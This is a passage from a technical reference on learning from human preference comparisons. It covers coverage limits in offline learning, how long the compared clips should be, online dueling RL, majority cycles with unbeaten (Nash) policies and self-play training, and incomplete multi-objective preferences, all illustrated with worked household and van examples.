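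The first step of the proof for linear rewards requires a fitting loss that curves upwards everywhere. When Zhu and colleagues extend that proof to smooth nonlinear rewards, their bound has a term that doesn't shrink as the data grow, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

The same obstacle arises when people can answer that two clips are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. With two or more objectives, no noise model that meets their basic requirements has a fitting loss that curves upwards everywhere. Their bound on the error in predicted answers also includes a term that more data doesn't remove.

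### Covering single steps and covering whole runs

Data that contain each step the best policy takes can be enough for a performance guarantee in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data also include the reward of every step, but may not be enough when people judge only whole runs.

Suppose a robot orders pizza or pasta on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a menu's value is the sum of the values of its two dishes. The data contain only the menus "pizza, pasta" and "pasta, pizza", equally often. One person values pizza at 1 and pasta at 0, and another has the opposite taste. Both value each menu in the data at 1, so they choose at random, and the robot can't tell which person is answering however many comparisons it sees. If it guesses wrong, it orders a menu worth 0 instead of the best menu, which has the person's favourite dish on both days and is worth 2. This can happen even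 though each day's choice in that best menu appears in half the data.

Zhan and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes a step and how often the data contain it. In the example, C is 2. For any C above 1 and any run of at least two steps, there are problems on which every method's expected loss stays above a fixed amount, however many comparisons it receives. A guarantee therefore needs a stronger assumption than a limit on C, such as a limit on the same ratio for whole trajectories, which can be as large as Cᴴ for runs of H steps.

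Such a large ratio isn't always harmful, as a calculation made for this reference shows. If the robot plans 20 days instead of two, and the data contain menus in which a fair coin decides each day's dish, the menu with pizza every day appears only once in about a million runs. If the person's score can be any function of the whole menu, the coverage is 1,024, and its square multiplies the number of comparisons by about a million.

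If the score is a sum over days, the coverage is only about 3.2. Suppose the learner overestimates pizza's lead over pasta by e every day. Two random menus serve different dishes on about half the days, and the errors on those days partly cancel, so E = e√10. The error in comparing pizza every day with an average menu is 10e. The coverage is this error divided by E, which is √10, and its square multiplies the number of comparisons by 10.

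The two-day example was difficult because Tuesday's dish always depended on Monday's. A designer who controls how the data are generated can therefore make judgements of whole outcomes far more useful by varying the steps independently. This is harder when one step determines which situations can arise later, as in most real tasks.

Comparing single actions also avoids the problem. Zhan and colleagues consider people who compare two actions in the same state by their optimal advantages. The data then have to cover the states that the best policy visits, but not its whole runs. The relevant range is also that of the advantages, which may be far smaller than that of total returns. In the corridor, no advantage is below −2, however long the run.

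This result also assumes that the best action is rarely ahead of another by only a tiny margin. It shares cumulative advantage's demanding assumption about what people know.

### How long the clips should be

A long clip risks a nearly unanimous answer, while a very short one may show too little to judge. A calculation with one unknown illustrates the balance. (It is this reference's own, and assumes the logit model with partial return.)

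Let w be the reward of some step, and suppose people compare a clip of k such steps with a clip in which nothing of value happens. One answer carries an amount of information about w equal to k² times the slope of the logistic function at kw. After many answers, the variance of the best estimate of w is about 1 divided by the total information. Suppose w = 0.4 and there is a run of 20 such steps to judge:

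| What people judge | Answers | Better clip chosen | Information per answer | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 1 | 99.97% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Clips of 5 steps | 4 | 88% | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| Single steps | 20 | 60% | 0.24 | 4.8 |

Four answers about medium clips give more information than 20 about single steps, and far more than one about the whole run. But if w is 0.04, the total information is 86 for the whole run, 25 for the medium clips and 5 for the single steps. Longer clips help when preferences are weak because they combine many small differences into one that people can notice.

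A comparison is most informative when the two clips differ by about 2.4 in score, a gap at which people choose the better clip 92 per cent of the time. A designer can't know the scores in advance but can observe how often people agree. If people nearly always agree, the clips are probably too long or too different.

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip, which suggests that their clips were not yet long enough for unanimity to become a problem. Choosing a clip length is harder with several unknown rewards, because a long clip mixes many kinds of step.

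### Choosing comparisons while learning

An online learner can seek out the answers that it lacks. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, analyse an agent that tries two policies in each round and then learns which of the two runs the person prefers. The score is linear in known features of the whole trajectory, so it needn't be a sum over steps. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent fits the weights to all the answers so far.
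2. It discards every policy that some other policy clearly beats, after allowing for uncertainty about the weights.
3. From the remaining policies, it picks the two that differ most in directions the past comparisons cover poorly.
4. It carries out each policy once, asks which run was better and records the answer.

The agent has not ruled out either policy as optimal, so both policies' losses shrink as its uncertainty shrinks. Comparing the two also reduces that uncertainty. In the van example, the agent would soon compare the shortcut with the main road again.

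Pacchiano and colleagues count the average loss of the two policies in each round. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, the regret grows in proportion to d√T, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the range of the scores. It doesn't depend on the number of states. If the agent must also learn the transition probabilities of an environment with S states and A actions, the bound gains terms proportional to H²√(SAdT) and H¹·⁵S√(AdT), where H is the length of a run. (These rates follow the theorems, which differ from the paper's abstract.)

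The bound covers the number of comparisons but not computing time. Because the score may depend on the whole trajectory, the agent has to search among policies that depend on the whole history. For the lamp robot, with ten decisions and 349,525 possible histories, there are more than 10^100,000 deterministic policies of this kind.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) instead reuse existing methods. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, they prove that if a noise model generates the choices from a reward, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the problem at "small or no extra costs". The main condition is that the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards it receives. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) summarises the result as showing that learning from preferences needs no more samples than learning from rewards.

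A simple scheme shows why such a reduction is possible. The algorithm keeps one reference run, asks people many times to compare each new run with it, and applies the inverse logistic function to the share of people who prefer the new one. This gives an estimate of how much better the new run is, which the algorithm can treat as a reward. If the two runs are about equally good, an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 answers. If they differ by 4, it takes about 5,700. The scheme is wasteful, since a learner that fits one reward to all the answers can use what it learns from one run to judge another. It also shows that the number of answers needed per run may be large even if it doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

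Zhan and colleagues find that comparisons of whole runs are intrinsically harder to learn from than rewards for single steps. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' conclusion, but Zhan and colleagues study offline learning, while Wang and colleagues study online learning. An online agent that has seen only varied menus can order pizza twice and ask about it, while an offline learner can use only the menus in its data.

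*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) considers an intermediate case, in which the learner can't act in the environment but can build a simulator from recorded runs and ask people to compare simulated runs. It uses optimistic estimates to choose informative questions about the optimal policy, and pessimistic estimates for situations far from its data. The number of answers it needs still depends on how well the recorded runs cover the optimal policy.

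Asking people to rank several options at once also yields more data per question. A ranking of K options contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, and a common shortcut treats them as separate answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that the weights estimated this way still converge to the true ones if rankings follow the usual extension of the logit model. But with enough data, fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives more precise estimates. In their simulations, the advantage was larger for rankings of nine options than for rankings of four.

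### When people also value where a clip ends

Apart from the results on single actions, these guarantees assume that people judge a clip by what happens inside it. If they follow bootstrapped return instead, and the learner still assumes partial return, the proof for linear rewards shows what goes wrong. (The argument is this reference's own.)

At the true weights, the slope of the fitting loss used to be pure noise, which averages out. Now people's choice probabilities differ systematically from the ones that the learner expects, by at most a quarter of the difference in value between the two end states. This part of the slope doesn't average out. The bound on E gains an extra term of up to

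(typical difference in end value) / (2γ)

where "typical" means the root mean square over the pairs in the data. This term doesn't depend on n, so beyond some point further answers no longer improve the guarantee.

Pessimism doesn't help, because the confidence set shrinks around the wrong weights. In an earlier example, people chose the clip with the worse of two actions 82 per cent of the time because it ended in a state they valued more. The worse action's true lead over the better one is −0.5. If a learner assumes partial return, its 95 per cent confidence interval for that lead is 1.0 to 2.0 after 100 comparisons and 1.45 to 1.55 after 10,000.

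The extra term disappears if both clips in every pair end in the same state or at the end of a run. If people instead compare clips by cumulative advantage and have correct beliefs, mistaking advantages for rewards is still harmless in the same environment. The guarantee also still holds there if the class of rewards contains the advantage function.

A designer can also add the end value to the model, using one extra weight for each state. The score remains linear and the same bound on E applies, but d increases, from 25 to 50 in Marklund and Van Roy's grid of 25 cells. End values also widen the range of the scores and so reduce γ, which may be why larger values slowed learning in their simulation.

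The learner must then also separate reward from value. If some trade-off between the two leaves every answer unchanged but changes the ranking of policies, the coverage is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The remaining loss is the kind of ambiguity that Lazzati and Metelli measure, and it can be reduced only by asking a different question.

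## Cyclic and incomplete preferences

Most of the guarantees so far assume that people's answers reflect a reward, or at least a total preorder. Real answers can violate this assumption because pooled choices may form a cycle, or because people may be unable to rank some pairs.

### A majority cycle

Ana, Ben and Chloe share a robot that can spend the afternoon cooking, cleaning or gardening. Each of them has a consistent ranking:

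| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cooking | Cleaning | Gardening |
| Ben | Cleaning | Gardening | Cooking |
| Chloe | Gardening | Cooking | Cleaning |

The majorities form a cycle:

- Cooking beats cleaning, with the votes of Ana and Chloe.
- Cleaning beats gardening, with the votes of Ana and Ben.
- Gardening beats cooking, with the votes of Ben and Chloe.

Every trajectory loses to another by two votes to one, so none is best.

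No reward can reproduce a cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that models like the logit model impose transitivity whether or not people's answers are transitive. With equally many answers for each pair, the best logit fit here gives all three activities the same score. It therefore predicts an even split where the true split is 67 to 33, and its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.64 for the true probabilities.

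### Policies that no other policy beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, and Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the best policy with a weaker goal. Let p(τ, τ′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers run τ to run τ′, with ties counting as one half. For two policies, let p(π, π′) be the average of this probability when each policy produces a run independently. A policy π is *unbeaten* if

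p(π, π′) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π′

Munos and colleagues call such a policy a Nash equilibrium, and Swamy and colleagues call it a minimax winner.

An unbeaten policy exists whenever the number of steps and the sets of actions and observations are finite and policies may depend on the history. The proof treats the choice of policy as a game between two players, each trying to produce the run that people prefer:

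1. Let v be the highest win rate that a player can guarantee, v = max over π of min over π′ of p(π, π′).
2. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v stays the same if the rival has to commit first. The theorem applies because a mixture of two policies is again a possible policy, and p averages over mixtures.
3. The game is symmetric, so a rival who commits first can also guarantee itself v. That leaves the other player with at most 1 − v.
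4. Therefore v = 1 − v, which makes v one half. A policy that guarantees v is unbeaten.

In the example, suppose the robot cooks, cleans and gardens with probabilities x, y and z. Against a rival that always cooks, its win rate is x/2 + y/3 + 2z/3, which is at least one half only if z ≥ y. The corresponding conditions are x ≥ z against a rival that always cleans and y ≥ x against one that always gardens. All three conditions hold only if the robot chooses each activity a third of the time.

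Suppose that in a larger community 40 per cent of people rank the activities like Ana, 30 per cent like Ben and 30 per cent like Chloe. The unbeaten policy cooks with probability 0.4, cleans with probability 0.2 and gardens with probability 0.4. A logit fit gives cooking the highest score, so a robot trained on it always cooks, although 60 per cent of people would rather it gardened. Swamy and colleagues use such cases to prove that reward-based methods can fail to find the unbeaten policy. If the robot starts from an even mixture of the three activities, such a method can only end with one activity, an even split between two, or an even split among all three.

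Munos and colleagues argue that unbeaten policies better reflect the diversity of people's preferences and change more smoothly with the make-up of the population. In their example of a near-perfect cycle, a tiny change in the population makes the reward-trained policy jump from one option to another, while the unbeaten probabilities barely move. However, reflecting diversity does not necessarily make a policy fair. When the share of people like Ana rises from a third to 40 per cent, the probability of gardening, their least favourite option, also rises.

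### What the win rate leaves out

A win rate measures how often a policy wins, but not by how much. Suppose a safe road always scores 1, while a risky road scores 100 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A person who follows the logit model prefers the safe run 66 per cent of the time, so the safe road is unbeaten, even though the risky road's expected score is ten times as high. Swamy and colleagues say that an unbeaten policy is optimal whenever a reward explains the preferences. This is true if the agent can choose its run outright, but not always if outcomes are random. Munos and colleagues warn that maximising a score and maximising wins can disagree even when the logit model is exactly right.

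The definition also compares sampled runs, whereas the rankings in earlier sections compared lotteries. If Ana, Ben and Chloe voted on the robot's probabilities themselves, no policy would be unbeaten. Moving some probability from cooking to gardening makes Ben and Chloe better off, and the same works for moving it from gardening to cleaning or from cleaning to cooking. Every policy gives at least one activity some probability, so a majority always wants a change. (This argument and the weather example below are this reference's own.)

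### Unbeaten at the start, beaten later

Suppose the robot has to garden if the sun shines, which happens half the time. If it rains, it can cook or clean. Before anyone knows the weather, the two plans compare as follows:

| Run from "clean if it rains" | Run from "cook if it rains" | Chance that the first run wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Gardening | 1/2 |
| Gardening | Cooking | 2/3 |
| Cleaning | Gardening | 2/3 |
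| Cleaning | Cooking | 1/3 |

All four rows are equally likely, so the plan to clean wins 54 per cent of the time. It also beats every plan that sometimes cooks, so it is the only unbeaten policy at the start. Once it rains, however, cooking beats cleaning by two to one. No policy is unbeaten both at the start and after it rains, because mixing both options with gardening reverses the preference between them. This reversal violates weak independence, the condition that guaranteed an optimal policy for total preorders.

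Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, adopt the view from the start. They train language models on preferences between whole conversations, and grade each reply by how likely the finished conversation is to be preferred to one that a rival policy conducts from the beginning. They argue that a good policy should also beat rivals that would never have reached the current situation. In the example, if the rival is the unbeaten policy, cleaning after rain has a win rate of 0.58 and cooking 0.50, so the robot cleans. This comparison seems reasonable if the agent's own decisions led to the situation, but here it sets the robot's choices after rain against sunny afternoons that are no longer available.

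A designer can avoid the problem in this case by comparing only runs with the same weather. The plan to cook then wins 58 per cent of the time, and it remains the majority's choice after rain. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues similarly require both conversations to start from the same prompt. Matching is harder when later events, such as a user's replies, depend on what the agent did.

### Learning by self-play

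Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, *Self-Play Preference Optimization*, needs no reward model. The game is symmetric, so one policy can play both sides. In each round, the algorithm samples several runs from the current policy and has people, or a model of their preferences, compare them. Each run's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method uses these rewards to improve the policy.

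When a robot mostly cooks, gardening beats its current policy. Once it mostly gardens, cleaning does, and so on around the cycle. Because the policy can keep cycling, the basic guarantee covers the average of all the policies so far. In an idealised version with H decisions, A actions and exact win rates, no policy beats the average after T rounds by more than 8H√(log A / T), measured as win rate minus loss rate. For ten decisions between two actions, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about 440,000 rounds. If one policy clearly beats all others, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T.

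In an experiment with three simulated populations whose pooled preferences formed a cycle, the algorithm found almost exactly the right probabilities, while a learner with a reward model typically settled on one option. Swamy and colleagues also defined a cyclic preference over the directions in which a simulated four-legged robot could walk. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles, as the theory of averages suggests.

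Storing many past policies is impractical for a large language model. Munos and colleagues' method, *Nash-MD*, avoids this by making the final policy converge. It penalises departures from a reference policy μ, with weight α, and each update trains the policy against a blend of the current policy and μ. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. In the original game, a rival policy π′ can beat that equilibrium policy more than half the time, but its win rate exceeds one half by at most α times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π′ from μ.

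Lang, Calandriello and colleagues extend this guarantee to decisions with many steps. Their algorithm, *MTPO*, updates the policy separately in each state, and the policy's distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. In their main test, a language model playing a teacher conversed with another playing a student, and a third model judged the conversations. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the best variant of MTPO won 86 per cent of comparisons against a model trained on a reward for whole conversations. A 770-million-parameter model trained with that variant won 71 per cent.

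These wins are weak evidence that cycles matter in practice. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues compared eight training methods, and the results rank them from best to worst without a cycle. In another test, where models sold cars and a true reward existed, MTPO trained on a learned preference model reached an average price of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for a learned reward. Part of the advantage may come from comparing each policy with its current self, whereas the reward model stays fixed as the policy changes.

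More recent work applies the same goal in other settings. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) treats the steps by which a diffusion model turns noise into an image as a trajectory, and assumes that people judge only the final image. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged. For each prompt, it samples N answers, uses a preference model to compare them in pairs (120 pairs for 16 answers), and computes unbeaten probabilities for choosing among them. It can solve this small game exactly by linear programming or approximately by self-play, with the same order of guarantee.

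### When some pairs have no ranking

In a cycle, every pair has a winner. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs without one. Suppose a person scores a van's plans for speed and for safety, and prefers one plan to another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one:

| Plan | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 8 | 2 |
| Careful | 2 | 8 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Sloppy | 7 | 1 |

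The person prefers the quick plan to the sloppy one but doesn't rank the quick plan against the careful one. No plan is at least as good as all the others, so none is optimal in the usual sense. A plan is *maximal* if no other plan is strictly better, so the quick and careful plans are both maximal.

Economists have represented such preferences in two ways, which Evren (2012) compares in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*. Robert Aumann (1962) looked for a single utility consistent with every preference the person has. Maximising it always gives a maximal lottery, but it also ranks pairs the person leaves unranked, so it can't show which pairs those are. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) instead used a set of utilities, where one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every utility in the set gives it at least as high an expected value.

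Maximising only one utility in the set can select a worse plan, since speed alone doesn't distinguish quick from a plan that is equally fast but less safe. Evren gives conditions under which every utility in the set respects strict preferences and the set contains all its limits. Under these conditions, if the available lotteries include all their mixtures, the maximal ones are exactly those that maximise some utility in the set. Mixtures matter because a coin toss between quick and careful averages 5 for both speed and safety, which beats the compromise plan, although neither quick nor careful beats it alone.

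Incomplete preferences cause less trouble over time than cyclic ones. If the agent chooses one of Aumann's utilities for whole runs and keeps to it, backward induction gives a policy that is maximal after every history. But the agent can end up worse off if it settles each unranked choice afresh. For example, a van might switch from a quick plan to a careful one, and later from the careful plan to a sloppy one. Neither new plan is worse than the one it replaces, but the sloppy plan is worse than the quick one on both counts.

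### Replacing a preference with a utility

Even a complete ranking may have no utility that reproduces it, as when one objective has strict priority over another. A designer who only wants the best policies doesn't need to reproduce the whole ranking. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, calls a utility *quasi-representative* if it has the same maximal policies as the preference. Suppose three actions give (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the first number has priority. The utility 10x + y correctly selects the third action, although it doesn't reproduce the ranking of all randomised policies.

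Rodriguez-Soto's theorem states that a quasi-representative utility exists in any finite environment if the preference is complete and transitive and has a maximal policy in every state. Because it requires completeness, the theorem doesn't cover unranked pairs. One version applies the utility to a policy's expected returns, and the other averages the utility over individual runs.

A check made for this reference found that the second version can't be right as stated. Machina's mother, who prefers a coin toss to giving either child the treat, can have complete and transitive preferences in which the fair toss is the only best policy. If utility is computed for each run and then averaged, the toss scores the average of the two sure outcomes, so it can't score higher than both. The proof assigns a score to each lottery separately, which an expected utility doesn't allow. Applying the utility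 to expected returns instead can represent her preferences, for example by penalising the difference between the children's expected shares.

Each state can have a maximal policy without any single policy being maximal in all of them. In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the utility is x² + y², and the agent first receives (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4). Evaluated from the start, (4, 4) is better, with a utility of 41 against 37. Evaluated at the moment of choice, (0, 6) is better, with 36 against 32. The preference reverses because the later comparison leaves out the reward already received, so the reversal disappears if the agent keeps a running total.

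### Comparisons with four answers

Drago and colleagues let people say that two clips are incomparable instead of forcing them to choose. People can also answer that the first clip is better, that the second is better, or that the two are equally good.

Their model gives each trajectory d utilities, one for each objective. Let δ be the list of differences between two trajectories. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

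| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | half the sum of δ |
| Second is better | minus half the sum of δ |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | β + γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) |

Here α and β describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive they are to conflict. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.6, the person calls the first clip better 88 per cent of the time if it leads by 3 on both speed and safety. If it leads by 3 on speed and trails by 3 on safety, they answer "incomparable" 78 per cent of the time.

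With varied enough comparisons, unlimited answers always determine the sum of the objectives, up to a constant. What else they determine depends on how many objectives there are:

- With two objectives, the answers also determine each one, apart from which is which and how strongly they conflict. The scale of the conflict remains open because a larger γ has the same effect as larger disagreements.
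- With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well, because rotating the disagreements changes neither the sum nor the standard deviation.

A policy that is best for the learned sum is therefore best for the true sum. If there are two objectives and the designer doesn't underestimate γ, every policy that maximises a weighted average of the learned objectives also maximises some weighted average of the true ones. With three objectives, another policy may do better on all three at once, but not by more than a quarter of the widest range among the objectives. With more than three, the guarantee covers only nearly equal weights.

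These results make the fourth answer useful for detecting conflict, but they don't show how to resolve it. The equal weights in the sum come from the model's formula, and a person who calls two clips incomparable hasn't endorsed those weights.

### Noise or part of the goal?

A designer might treat cycles and gaps as mistakes that a reward model rightly smooths away, and some apparent cycles are mistakes. If people are indifferent between three runs and an odd number of them compare each pair, chance alone produces a majority cycle a quarter of the time. Smoothing also helps. When Swamy and colleagues reversed some answers at random, their method did noticeably worse than the reward model on some tasks and matched it on others.

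Collecting more answers can distinguish the two explanations. A cycle produced by chance fades as answers accumulate, whereas the cycle among Ana, Ben and Chloe stays at two to one. That cycle isn't noise, because nobody in the household has made a mistake. It is less clear whether single individuals also have stable cycles. Swamy and colleagues cite psychological evidence that they do, while Munos and colleagues describe this as a long-standing research question.

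The cycle need not be anyone's goal, since pooling removes the record of who gave each answer and how much they cared. If the designer keeps that record and can compare strengths of preference between people, a weighted sum of their utilities gives a total preorder again, although different discount rates would still cause conflicts over time. Such comparisons are controversial, and an unbeaten policy is a reasonable fallback without them. If the robot can serve each person separately, it needs neither the comparisons nor the fallback.

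Slightly improving one option helps distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. Someone who finds the quick and careful plans equally good should prefer a slightly faster version of the quick plan to the careful one, while someone who can't rank the two plans probably still won't be able to. Forced choices hide this difference because both people may choose each plan equally often.

Drago and colleagues point out that people may also answer "incomparable" because a clip is confusing or the question is ambiguous, but their model treats every such answer as a conflict between objectives. Discarding all of these answers, which they describe as common practice, loses the real conflicts. Asking people why they gave the answer would let the designer keep the conflicts and discard the confused answers.
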